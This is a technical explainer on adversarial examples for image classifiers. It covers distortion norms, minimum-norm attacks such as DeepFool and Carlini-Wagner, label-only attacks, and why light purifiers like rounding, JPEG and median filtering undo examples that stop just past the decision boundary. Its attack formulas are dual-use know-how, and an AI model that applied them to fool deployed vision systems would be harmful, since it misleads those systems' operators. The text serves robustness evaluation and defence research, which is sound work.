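# Adversarial examples close to a decision boundary: why one purification step can undo them, and how to test whether that is robustness

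## Classifiers, attacks and purifiers: the background

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The altered picture typically looks the same to a person as the original, but a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. One family of defences leaves the network unchanged and processes the picture first to try to remove the alteration. This processing can be as elaborate as passing the picture through a generative model or as simple as rounding its pixel values. Simple processing often works surprisingly well against attacks that make the smallest alteration they can. This may be because the classifier has become harder to fool, or because nobody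 designed the attack to survive any processing.

### Images, logits and the decision boundary

A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image has three numbers per pixel. Researchers usually scale these values to lie between 0 and 1, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) do in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Two standard test sets are MNIST, whose handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels and so have 3,072 numbers each. The 784 values of an MNIST image are the coordinates of a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Altering the image moves the point, and a slight alteration moves it a short distance.

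A classifier takes such a point and returns one score per class. These raw scores are the *logits*, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write as $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$ for $C$ classes. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label. Most networks then apply the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

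Suppose a classifier gives a picture a logit of 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck". It labels the picture "cat", and softmax turns the logits into probabilities of about 81%, 18% and under 1%. The *logit margin*, the highest logit minus the next highest, is 1.5. The margin is more informative than the probability because softmax saturates. With two classes, margins of 10 and 20 both give the winner more than 99.99%, but overturning a margin of 20 takes twice as large a shift in the logits.

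The *decision boundary* is the surface where the top two logits tie, so the margin is zero and the predicted class changes. For example, suppose a classifier labels two-pixel images by which pixel is brighter. Its logit for "left" is ten times the left pixel's value, and its logit for "right" is ten times the right pixel's value. The image (0.6, 0.4) gets logits 6 and 4, so its label is "left" with a margin of 2. The boundary is the line where both pixels are equal.

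The decision boundary of a real network bends through thousands of dimensions, so nobody can draw it. But an attacker with full access to the network can compute a gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast a score rises or falls as that pixel gets brighter. Most of the attacks that matter here follow gradients.

### Measuring the change

Write $x$ for the clean image, $x'$ for the altered one and $\delta = x' - x$ for the change. The size of $\delta$ is the *distortion*, and it depends on the choice of norm, the rule that turns a list of pixel changes into a single number. Carlini and Wagner describe three that researchers commonly use. The $L_0$ norm counts the changed pixels. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. Here are two ways of altering a 784-pixel digit:

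| Change to the image | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pixels, by 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| All 784 pixels, by 0.01 each | 784 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The two changes have nearly the same $L_2$ distortion, but the second is twenty times smaller under $L_\infty$ and as large as possible under $L_0$. Whether a change is small therefore depends on the norm. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under $L_0$, however many of its three colour values differ. They also warn that no norm perfectly measures what a person would notice.

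Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, so the smallest step between levels is 1/255, or about 0.004. A common $L_\infty$ limit is 8/255, or about 0.03.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain how such small changes can flip a label, using a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, $w \cdot x$. A change $\delta$ to the image shifts this score by $w \cdot \delta$. If every pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the total shift is $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The shift therefore grows with $n$, while the $L_\infty$ distortion stays at $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the score moves by about 0.8 for an MNIST digit and 3.1 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

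The small changes add up to a large change in the score because they are aligned with the weights. Zero-mean random noise of the same size raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so its expected effect on the sum is zero. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

### Two ways to pose the attack

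Let $y$ be the true label of the clean image $x$. An altered image $x'$ is adversarial if it stays close to $x$ but the class with the highest logit is no longer $y$. In an *untargeted* attack any wrong class will do, while in a *targeted* attack the attacker chooses the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with face recognition, where a person dodging the system only needs to be identified as somebody else, but an impersonator needs to be identified as one particular person. An attacker can also use a targeted attack for an untargeted purpose by running it against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to $x$.

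Designers of spam filters were dealing with deliberately evasive inputs well before deep learning. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues began the study of such inputs in deep networks, and named them "adversarial examples", in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image $x$ and a target label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$, measured in the $L_2$ norm, such that the classifier assigns $l$ to $x + r$ and every pixel of $x + r$ stays between 0 and 1. This problem generally can't be solved exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the classifier's loss on the target label, and searched for a weight that made the classifier assign $l$ with little distortion.

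Researchers have since settled on two formulations, which differ in what they optimise and what they hold fixed. In untargeted form, a *minimum-norm attack* solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y,$$

and a *fixed-budget attack* solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

In both, $x + \delta$ must remain a valid image. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier favours the true class less; the usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$. The budget $\varepsilon$ is the distortion limit that the evaluator sets in advance. (Some papers flip the sign of the loss and minimise it, which comes to the same thing.)

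*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) presents the two kinds of attack as opposite ends of a trade-off between a confident misclassification and a small change to the input. For example, the toy classifier labels (0.6, 0.4) "left" with a margin of 2. The nearest boundary point in $L_2$ is (0.5, 0.5), about 0.14 away, so a minimum-norm attack can stop just beyond it, for example at (0.499, 0.501), where the label is "right" by a margin of 0.02. A fixed-budget attack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.2 goes to (0.4, 0.6), where the label is "right" by a margin of 2. Both attacks succeed, and a table that only counts changed labels would score them the same.

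The standard fixed-budget attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). For an $L_\infty$ budget, one update rule covers all three:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. Taking the sign discards the gradient's size, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value or left the range from 0 to 1.

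FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$. On the toy image, the signs are minus for the left pixel and plus for the right, so one step at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ gives (0.4, 0.6). BIM, from Kurakin and colleagues' *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. PGD uses essentially the same iteration. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues run it from many random starting points inside the budget to explore much of the allowed region.

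The attack keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, because its update rule has no condition that stops it there. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that such attacks typically use the whole budget, whereas minimum-norm attacks usually end up closer to the clean image. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are prominent minimum-norm attacks. The 2022 paper calls attacks that use the whole budget "minimum-confidence", referring to confidence in the true class, while *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls them "maximum-confidence", referring to confidence in the wrong class.

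### Purifiers, and attackers who know about them

A *purifier* is any processing that a defender applies to an image before classification to remove adversarial changes. It is a function $P$ from images to images, and the system outputs the top class of $f(P(x'))$ instead of $f(x')$. *DBLP* (2025), which proposes one such method, aims for the purified image to closely approximate the clean one and for the classifier to label it correctly. The second aim can be met without the first, because a purified image may keep most of the adversarial change and still be on the correct side of the decision boundary.

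The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples. Purification is instead a preprocessing step (*NADD*, 2026), so a defender can add a purifier to a classifier that somebody else trained. Much of the recent work builds purifiers from generative models, which have learned what natural images look like and can rebuild a picture to match. These purifiers can be slow.

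A *light purifier* takes little computation and barely changes the picture. One example is rounding each pixel to one of 32 evenly spaced levels, which changes no pixel value by more than about 0.016, roughly half the common budget of 8/255. Other examples are a small median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its immediate neighbourhood; JPEG compression, which discards some fine detail; and adding weak random noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes filtering and JPEG purifiers as close to the identity function, meaning that their output is nearly the same as their input.

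How much a purifier achieves depends heavily on whether the attacker took it into account. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) separates a *static* adversary, who is unaware of any defence and uses existing methods as they stand, from an *adaptive* one, who knows the defence and tailors the attack to it. A static attacker is not necessarily ignorant of the classifier. *AuxBlocks* (2019) has the static attacker know the original model's parameters but not the defence's, and the adaptive attacker know both. For a minimum-norm attack, the difference can come down to one symbol in the constraint. The static attacker requires

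$$\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y,$$

and the adaptive attacker requires

$$\arg\max_c f_c(P(x+\delta)) \neq y.$$

A solution to the static problem carries no promise about the adaptive one, since the purifier appears nowhere in it.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence must also be current. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, so if the defender later changes the purifier, the evaluation needs a new attack. Changing the constraint may also not be enough to build an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call adaptive attacks the de facto standard for evaluating defences, but stress that they cannot be automated and must be carefully tuned to each defence. *On Evaluating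 Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility".

Static minimum-norm attacks are still well regarded as a way to measure an image's distance to the decision boundary, because any change that flips the label puts an upper bound on that distance, and a smaller change gives a tighter bound. Scionis and colleagues therefore count an attack as stronger when it succeeds with smaller budgets. By that measure, the attack that stops at (0.499, 0.501) is stronger than any attack that goes further. Yet such examples often lose their effect after rounding or a small median filter, which also changes the image very little. The attacker computed each pixel's change from the classifier's gradients, but rounding and filtering don't use the classifier at all. If small changes matter mainly when they align with the classifier's weights, it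 is odd that changes made without the classifier can restore the correct label.

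## Making minimum-norm examples, and why they stop just past the boundary

Any minimum-norm attack ends close to the decision boundary because it looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. If an attack finds a change $\delta$ that makes a wrong class's logit strictly larger than the true class's, shrinking $\delta$ by a small enough fraction keeps it larger, because a network's logits vary continuously with the pixel values. The smaller change also succeeds, so $\delta$ wasn't the smallest successful change.

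Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for two classes. The argument for any number of classes is nearly the same. Let

$$g(t) = f_y(x+t\delta) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x+t\delta), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

be the lead of the true class $y$ after a fraction $t$ of the change. The classifier labels the clean image correctly, so $g(0) > 0$, and the full change lands strictly inside a wrong class, so $g(1) < 0$. Because $g$ is continuous, it is still negative for some $t$ just below 1. The change $t\delta$ then succeeds with a distortion of only $t\|\delta\|$. It also gives a valid image, since every pixel lies between its clean value and its altered value. So no point strictly inside a wrong class can be the minimiser, and only the boundary is left.

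The top logits tie at the boundary, so whether a smallest successful change exists depends on how ties are counted. Brau and colleagues count a tie as a failure to classify, so their minimum exists and lies exactly on the boundary. If a tie doesn't count as a success, any successful change can be made slightly smaller, so there is no minimum and the attack has to stop some small step past the boundary.

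The proof also fails for the $L_0$ norm. If a perturbation changes three pixels, a scaled-down version still changes three pixels, so an $L_0$ minimiser can be deep inside the wrong class. The argument holds for $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, the norms used to make most of the examples that light purifiers undo.

### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. This classifier computes one score, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, whose sign determines the label. If $f$ is the first class's logit minus the second's, then $|f|$ is the logit margin.

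To carry an image $x_0$ to the boundary, a change $r$ must cancel the score, so $w \cdot r = -f(x_0)$. The size of $w \cdot r$ is never more than $\|w\|_2\,\|r\|_2$, and it reaches that limit only when $r$ is parallel to $w$. The cheapest change therefore runs straight along $w$:

$$r^* = -\frac{f(x_0)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|r^*\|_2 = \frac{|f(x_0)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

At the point $(2, 1)$, the function $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ has a score of $6 + 4 - 5 = 5$. These aren't valid pixel values, but the geometry is the same. The vector $w = (3, 4)$ has length 5, so the boundary is $5/5 = 1$ away. The formula gives $r^* = (-0.6, -0.8)$, which moves the point to $(1.4, 0.2)$, where the score is exactly 0.

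A score of 0 is a tie, so DeepFool multiplies the change by $1 + \eta$, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use $\eta = 0.02$. The change becomes $(-0.612, -0.816)$ and the score falls from 5 to −0.1, so the wrong class now leads by 0.1. For any linear classifier, a 2% overshoot gives the wrong class 2% of the margin that the right class had.

A neural network has no such formula, but near any point it is roughly linear. DeepFool computes the score and its gradient at the current image, takes the exact step for the linear function with that score and gradient, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that with two classes this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

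A curved function of one variable shows why the overshoot is needed. Take $f(x) = x^2 - 2$, which has its boundary at $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$, and start at $x = 3$. The first three steps reach 1.833, 1.462 and 1.415. In exact arithmetic, the sequence converges to the boundary but never crosses it, so the label never changes. The total change after three steps is −1.585. Making that change 2% longer gives $x = 1.383$, which is across the boundary, with $f$ about −0.09.

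With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each other class's linearised boundary at every step and moves to the nearest one. For class $k$, the estimated distance is the gap between its logit and the original class's logit, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. The nearest boundary may belong to a class other than the one with the second-highest logit. If the second-highest logit is 1 below the original class's and the gradient difference has length 2, that boundary is about 0.5 away. If another class's logit is 3 below but the gradient difference has length 10, its boundary is only about 0.3 away.

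The method also works for other norms. For $L_\infty$, the smallest step changes every pixel by the same amount, $|f| / \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the worked example, both coordinates fall by $5/7 \approx 0.71$.

In the DeepFool experiments, a few iterations were usually enough to fool the network. On a small MNIST network, the average change was 20% of the image's own $L_2$ norm, against 25% for the older method of Szegedy and colleagues. FGSM's average change was 100%, measured at the smallest budget that fooled the network on 90% of the images. DeepFool took about a tenth of a second per image, and the older method took more than four seconds. On GoogLeNet, a much larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, DeepFool's change was 0.19% of the image's norm.

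### The Carlini-Wagner attack

DeepFool stops when the label changes. Carlini and Wagner instead return to the weighted sum of Szegedy and colleagues, with a new term for misclassification, and minimise it by gradient descent. For a target class $t$, their $L_2$ attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x+\delta) - f_t(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\right).$$

The inner difference is how far the target class trails the best other class, so it is positive while the attack is failing and negative once the target leads. The outer maximum sets a floor of $-\kappa$ on this term, where $\kappa$ is the confidence parameter. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, a larger lead no longer lowers the total, and only the distortion term still has a gradient.

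The linear example makes the balance visible. Moving a distance $s$ straight towards the boundary costs $s^2$ in distortion and cuts the original class's lead to $5 - 5s$. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack minimises

$$s^2 + c \cdot \max(5 - 5s,\ 0).$$

Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is $2s - 5c$. If $c = 0.2$, the slope reaches zero at $s = 0.5$, so the attack stops halfway to the boundary and fails. If $c$ is at least 0.4, the expression keeps falling until $s = 1$. With $\kappa = 0$, a bare misclassification is enough, so beyond $s = 1$ the second term is zero while the first keeps growing, and the minimum is exactly at the boundary. With $\kappa = 5$ and a large enough $c$, the minimum moves to $s = 2$, where the wrong class leads by 5. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa = 0$ for their own attacks.

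In this example, every $c$ above 0.4 gives the same answer. On a real network, a large $c$ makes the early steps of gradient descent greedy, reducing the misclassification term as fast as possible without regard to distortion. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but produced worse examples. They use binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. The distortion at that $c$ was within 5% of the lowest over all values of $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

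They chose the misclassification term by comparing seven candidates. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, did badly because no single $c$ works throughout the search. Its gradient averaged about one millionth near the clean image and about one half at the closest adversarial example, so a constant large enough to start the search is far too large near the boundary. The target class's logit, by contrast, rises almost linearly along the straight line from a clean image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on the 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images they checked.

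The attack treats pixel values as real numbers, so Carlini and Wagner round the result to the levels that an image file can store. Rounding moves each value by at most about 0.002. They report that this rarely affects FGSM examples with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but that they cannot ignore it for their own much smaller changes. When rounding undoes the attack, they alter one pixel value at a time until it works again, and this search never failed. This matters for purification because it shows that even the small changes made by saving an image can undo the attack.

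### Later attacks

The Carlini-Wagner attack is slow because it runs a complete optimisation for every trial value of $c$. The Decoupling Direction and Norm attack (DDN), which Rony and colleagues published in 2019, does not use $c$. As Brau and colleagues describe it, DDN takes a gradient step that raises the classifier's ordinary training loss, then rescales the total change so that the image lies on a sphere of a given radius around the clean image. The gradient therefore affects only the direction of the change. If the resulting point is adversarial, the radius shrinks for the next step, and if not, it grows. The image soon moves back and forth across the boundary, and the attack keeps the adversarial point closest to the clean image.

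The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), from Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted adversarial examples with a fast adaptive boundary attack* (2020), is closer to DeepFool. At each step it linearises the classifier and finds the nearest point on the linearised boundary, with pixel values kept in range. DeepFool measures each step from the current image, so it can drift sideways as the steps add up. FAB also projects the clean image onto the same linearised boundary and mixes the two results, which pulls the search back towards the clean image. Whenever an iterate crosses into a wrong class, FAB moves it part of the way back towards the clean image and continues from there. It ends with a short search along the line to the clean image.

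The 2021 Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) extends DDN's idea to the $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms. (The $L_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.) Until it finds its first adversarial example, FMN sets the radius with DeepFool's estimate, the remaining gap in logits divided by the length of the gradient. After that, according to Scionis and colleagues' summary, it shrinks the radius towards the smallest distortion found so far if the current point is adversarial, and expands it otherwise. The adjustments get smaller during the run, so the search settles around the boundary.

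All these methods need gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses "blackbox" for an attacker who can observe only a model's outputs, and some blackbox attacks need only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack, from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels, such as random noise. Each iteration proposes a random step that keeps the distance to the clean image unchanged, followed by a small step towards the clean image. The attack accepts the proposal only if the label is still wrong. The image therefore moves along the boundary, on the mislabelled side, while getting closer to the clean image.

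HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), needs far fewer queries because it estimates a direction from labels. It first runs a binary search along the line between an adversarial image and the clean one until it is almost on the boundary. There it tries many small random changes and records which of them produce a wrong label. It averages the changes, with a plus sign for a wrong label and a minus sign for a correct one, to estimate the direction in which the wrong class gains most. The attack steps in that direction, then uses binary search to return to the boundary. It returns after every step because further inside the wrong class every small change would produce the same label, which would give no information about the direction. Its output therefore lies just past the boundary.

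### How the attacks compare now

For years, papers introducing new attacks reported that they beat earlier ones, but each paper used its own models and its own limit on computation. AttackBench, from Cinà and colleagues, ran the same tests on 102 implementations of 20 attacks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each implementation had the same cap on queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distortion any attack found. An attack scores 100% if it matches that distortion on every image, and less the more distortion it needs.

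In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that four attacks consistently perform best: DDN, the $L_0$ attack σ-zero, PDPGD, and APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The implementation can matter more than the algorithm. On CIFAR-10, APGD scores 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, which Cinà and colleagues attribute to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. The AttackBench tests also showed that many implementations return the last image they tried instead of the closest successful one. Anyone who plans to purify "minimum-norm" examples should check for this, because the last image may not be near the minimum.

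In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues went a step further and asked which combination of attacks finds the smallest changes for a given number of queries. Their pool of seven minimum-norm attacks includes neither DeepFool nor the Carlini-Wagner attack. It does include APGD<sub>min</sub>, their own conversion of APGD into a minimum-norm attack. They compared the combinations with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks (FAB among them) that the RobustBench leaderboard uses to rank defences. With 12,000 queries per image, the allocations and results were as follows:

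| Norm | Attack with the most queries | Its queries | Test models on which the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | σ-zero | 8,500 | no AutoAttack version |
| $L_1$ | APGD<sub>min</sub> | 9,000 | 13 of 13 |
| $L_2$ | PDGD (a relative of PDPGD) | 6,100 | 12 of 13 |
| $L_\infty$ | APGD<sub>min</sub> | 7,500 | 10 of 13 |

DDN, one of the leaders in AttackBench, was in the pool but got no queries in the $L_2$ combination. The selection favours attacks that succeed where the others fail, so this doesn't make DDN a poor attack. The last column compares performance over the whole range of distortions, but at AutoAttack's own $L_\infty$ budget the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, although the average difference was just 0.2 percentage points. All 30 models were defended, so the ranking might differ for ordinary networks.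 Scionis and colleagues also warn that their gradient-based pool doesn't faithfully evaluate defences with non-differentiable components, and rounding is non-differentiable.

### Why evaluators want the smallest change

A fixed-budget attack tests images at one distortion limit. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest distortion that makes the classifier mislabel each image, so the distances it finds can be used to bound accuracy at every limit. Suppose it finds distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for five correctly classified images. The classifier's accuracy on those images under attack is then at most 80% at a limit of 0.15, at most 40% at 0.5, and zero from 0.9 upwards.

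These distances are only upper bounds, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. For example, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness during this training with both DeepFool and FGSM. The FGSM measurements exaggerated the effect of the training and did not show a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data.

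Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to estimate the distance to the boundary during training, on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. After a jump in the first pass through the data, the average distance kept falling, even while the test error was still improving. Adversarial training largely prevented the fall. Because DeepFool gives upper bounds on the distance, part of the fall could in principle come from DeepFool getting closer to the true minimum as the network changes. A second attack with a different method would help to distinguish this from a real fall in distance.

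Brau and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a bound in the other direction. Let $t$ be the distance from a clean image to the boundary along the gradient, and $d$ the true shortest distance. For a smooth classifier and an image close enough to the boundary, they prove that

$$\frac{t}{\rho} < d \le t, \qquad \text{with } \rho \text{ between } \sqrt{2} \text{ and } 2.$$

The true distance is then more than half the measured distance. How close the input must be for this to hold depends on how sharply the classifier's score curves, which is hard to establish for a real network, so they estimate it from experiments.

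No such guarantee covers DeepFool in general. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the algorithm is greedy and may not find the smallest change. The change it finds can be much larger. When Xu, Evans and Qi tested defences in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), they left DeepFool out of their MNIST experiments because the digits it produced had become unrecognisable. Such an image may well lie just past the boundary, because DeepFool stops once the label changes, but it is far from the clean digit. An evaluator therefore has to check both the distance to the boundary and the size of the distortion.

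### Checking where an example lies

The quickest check is to compute the adversarial image's logit margin. A DeepFool example, or a Carlini-Wagner example with $\kappa = 0$, should have a margin close to zero. If the margin is large, the attack may not have converged, or the software may have used a nonzero default for $\kappa$ or returned the wrong iterate.

Whether a margin counts as close to zero depends on the network. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 leaves the boundary where it is but makes every margin ten times larger. Dividing the adversarial example's margin by the clean image's margin gives a more informative number. In the linear example this is 0.1/5, or 2%, the same as the overshoot. On a real network the ratio and the overshoot will agree only roughly.

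Bisection measures the overshoot directly and needs only labels. Consider the images $x + t(x' - x)$, which run from the clean image at $t = 0$ to the adversarial one at $t = 1$. Test the midpoint. If its label is correct, the crossing lies in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. Each further test halves the interval again. If the crossing is at $t^*$, then

$$\text{overshoot} = \frac{1 - t^*}{t^*}.$$

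In the worked DeepFool example, the label is correct at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.96875, and wrong at 0.984. Two more tests put the crossing between 0.977 and 0.980, which gives an overshoot between 2.0% and 2.4%, compared with the true value of 2%.

The same check distinguishes the two attacks on the toy image (0.6, 0.4). The minimum-norm result (0.499, 0.501) has an overshoot of 1%. The fixed-budget result (0.4, 0.6) has an overshoot of 100%, so it is as far past the boundary as the clean image was in front of it. Bisection can also improve an attack, because if the crossing is well below $t = 1$, a point just past it is an adversarial example with less distortion.

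The line may cross the boundary more than once, for instance by passing through a thin slice of another class. Bisection then finds one of the crossings, but not necessarily the first. Brau and colleagues use bisection in their attack and reduce this risk by first trying points at a half, a quarter, an eighth of the range and so on, then starting from the nearest one that is misclassified. The last crossing before the adversarial image also matters for judging a purifier, because the image must move back along the line to that point before its label changes. Classifying a hundred evenly spaced points along the line will usually reveal the first and last crossings, and takes a hundred forward passes.

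## Why one light purification step brings back the correct label

A filter that removes part of an adversarial change moves the picture back towards the clean image. A minimum-norm example lies just past the decision boundary, so removing a small part of the change can be enough to restore the correct label. How much the filter must remove depends on how far the example overshoots the boundary and on what else the filter does to the picture.

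Suppose the boundary between the true class and the wrong one is flat near the image. Let $n$ be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing into the wrong class, and let $d$ be the clean image's distance to the boundary. Only movement along $n$ affects the label, because movement parallel to the boundary doesn't change the distance to it. An adversarial example with overshoot $h$ has moved a distance $(1+h)d$ along $n$.

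The difference between the purified picture and the clean one splits into two parts:

$$P(x') - x = [P(x') - P(x)] + [P(x) - x].$$

The first part is what remains of the adversarial change. If a share $a$ of its movement along $n$ survives, this part contributes $a(1+h)d$. The second part is what the purifier does to the clean image. Write $e$ for its movement along $n$, which is positive if the purifier pushes the picture towards the boundary and negative if it pushes the picture away. The correct label returns when the total is less than $d$:

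$$a(1+h)d + e < d, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad a < \frac{1 - e/d}{1+h}.$$

The share of the change that the purifier has to remove is then as follows:

| Overshoot $h$ | Removal needed if $e = 0$ | Removal needed if $e = 0.1d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | more than 2% | more than 12% |
| 10% | more than 9% | more than 18% |
| 100% | more than 50% | more than 55% |
| 300% | more than 75% | more than 78% |

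The first row describes a typical DeepFool example. In the last row, the perturbation is four times as long as it needed to be to change the label, so the purifier must remove three quarters of it.

A purifier can do this without access to the classifier because the attacker has already aligned the adversarial change $\delta$ with the classifier's weights. Shrinking $\delta$ by 2% adds $-0.02\,\delta$ to the picture, which is just as well aligned with the weights but in the opposite direction. The purifier's other changes usually aren't aligned with the weights, so their effects on the score largely cancel and $e$ stays small.

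This model is simplified, since a real boundary curves, other classes have boundaries nearby, and $a$ and $e$ vary from image to image. An evaluator can estimate $a$ and $e$ for a given image by taking $n$ from the gradient of the logit difference at the crossing point, then measuring the components of $P(x') - P(x)$ and $P(x) - x$ along $n$.

### What rounding, JPEG and filters remove

Rounding either erases a small change or enlarges it. With 32 levels, the step between levels is about 0.032. If an attack raises a pixel from 0.520 to 0.524, both values round to 0.516 and the change disappears. If it raises a pixel from 0.531 to 0.535, the pixel crosses the midpoint between two levels, and the change grows from 0.004 to 0.032. When clean values are spread evenly between the levels, a change of 0.004 crosses a midpoint one time in eight and becomes eight times larger when it does. Rounding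 therefore does not shrink the change on average, and $a$ is about 1.

Rounding adds an error of up to half a step at each pixel, which behaves much like random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.009. If the original image is 0.1 from a flat boundary and the attack overshoots by 2%, this error moves the adversarial image back across the boundary by chance about 41% of the time.

Rounding works far better when the clean values are already at or near one of the rounding levels. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are close to pure black or pure white, so rounding to two levels removes nearly every change smaller than about 0.5, and $a$ falls close to 0.

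JPEG gets the same advantage on photographs by rounding the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixel values. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as 64 coefficients, each measuring the strength of one pattern, from coarse to fine. It then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of some step, generally with larger steps for the finer patterns. In a typical photograph most fine coefficients are near zero, so they round to zero with or without a small change. With a step of 40, for example, if the attack raises a fine coefficient from 3 to 5, both values round to 0. These sizes are realistic because the transform preserves Euclidean length, so a change of 2 brightness levels at every pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, changes each coefficient by about 2 if spread evenly over them. The coarse coefficients take many different values, so JPEG lets the coarse part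 of an adversarial change through with some rounding error.

A median filter's effect depends on how the attack's change varies between neighbouring pixels. If a patch of the clean image is uniform and the attack moves every pixel in it up or down by the same amount, with signs as irregular as coin tosses, a 3-by-3 median filter gives each pixel the majority sign of the nine in its window. The pixel's own sign affects the outcome only when the other eight split four against four, which happens 27% of the time, so $a$ is about 0.27. For a blur that averages the same nine pixels, $a$ is about one ninth.

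Some other patterns survive filtering better. If the signs alternate like a chessboard, five of the nine pixels in any window share the centre's sign, so the median filter leaves the whole change intact, while the blur still reduces it to a ninth. Both filters leave a change intact if it shifts the entire patch by the same amount.

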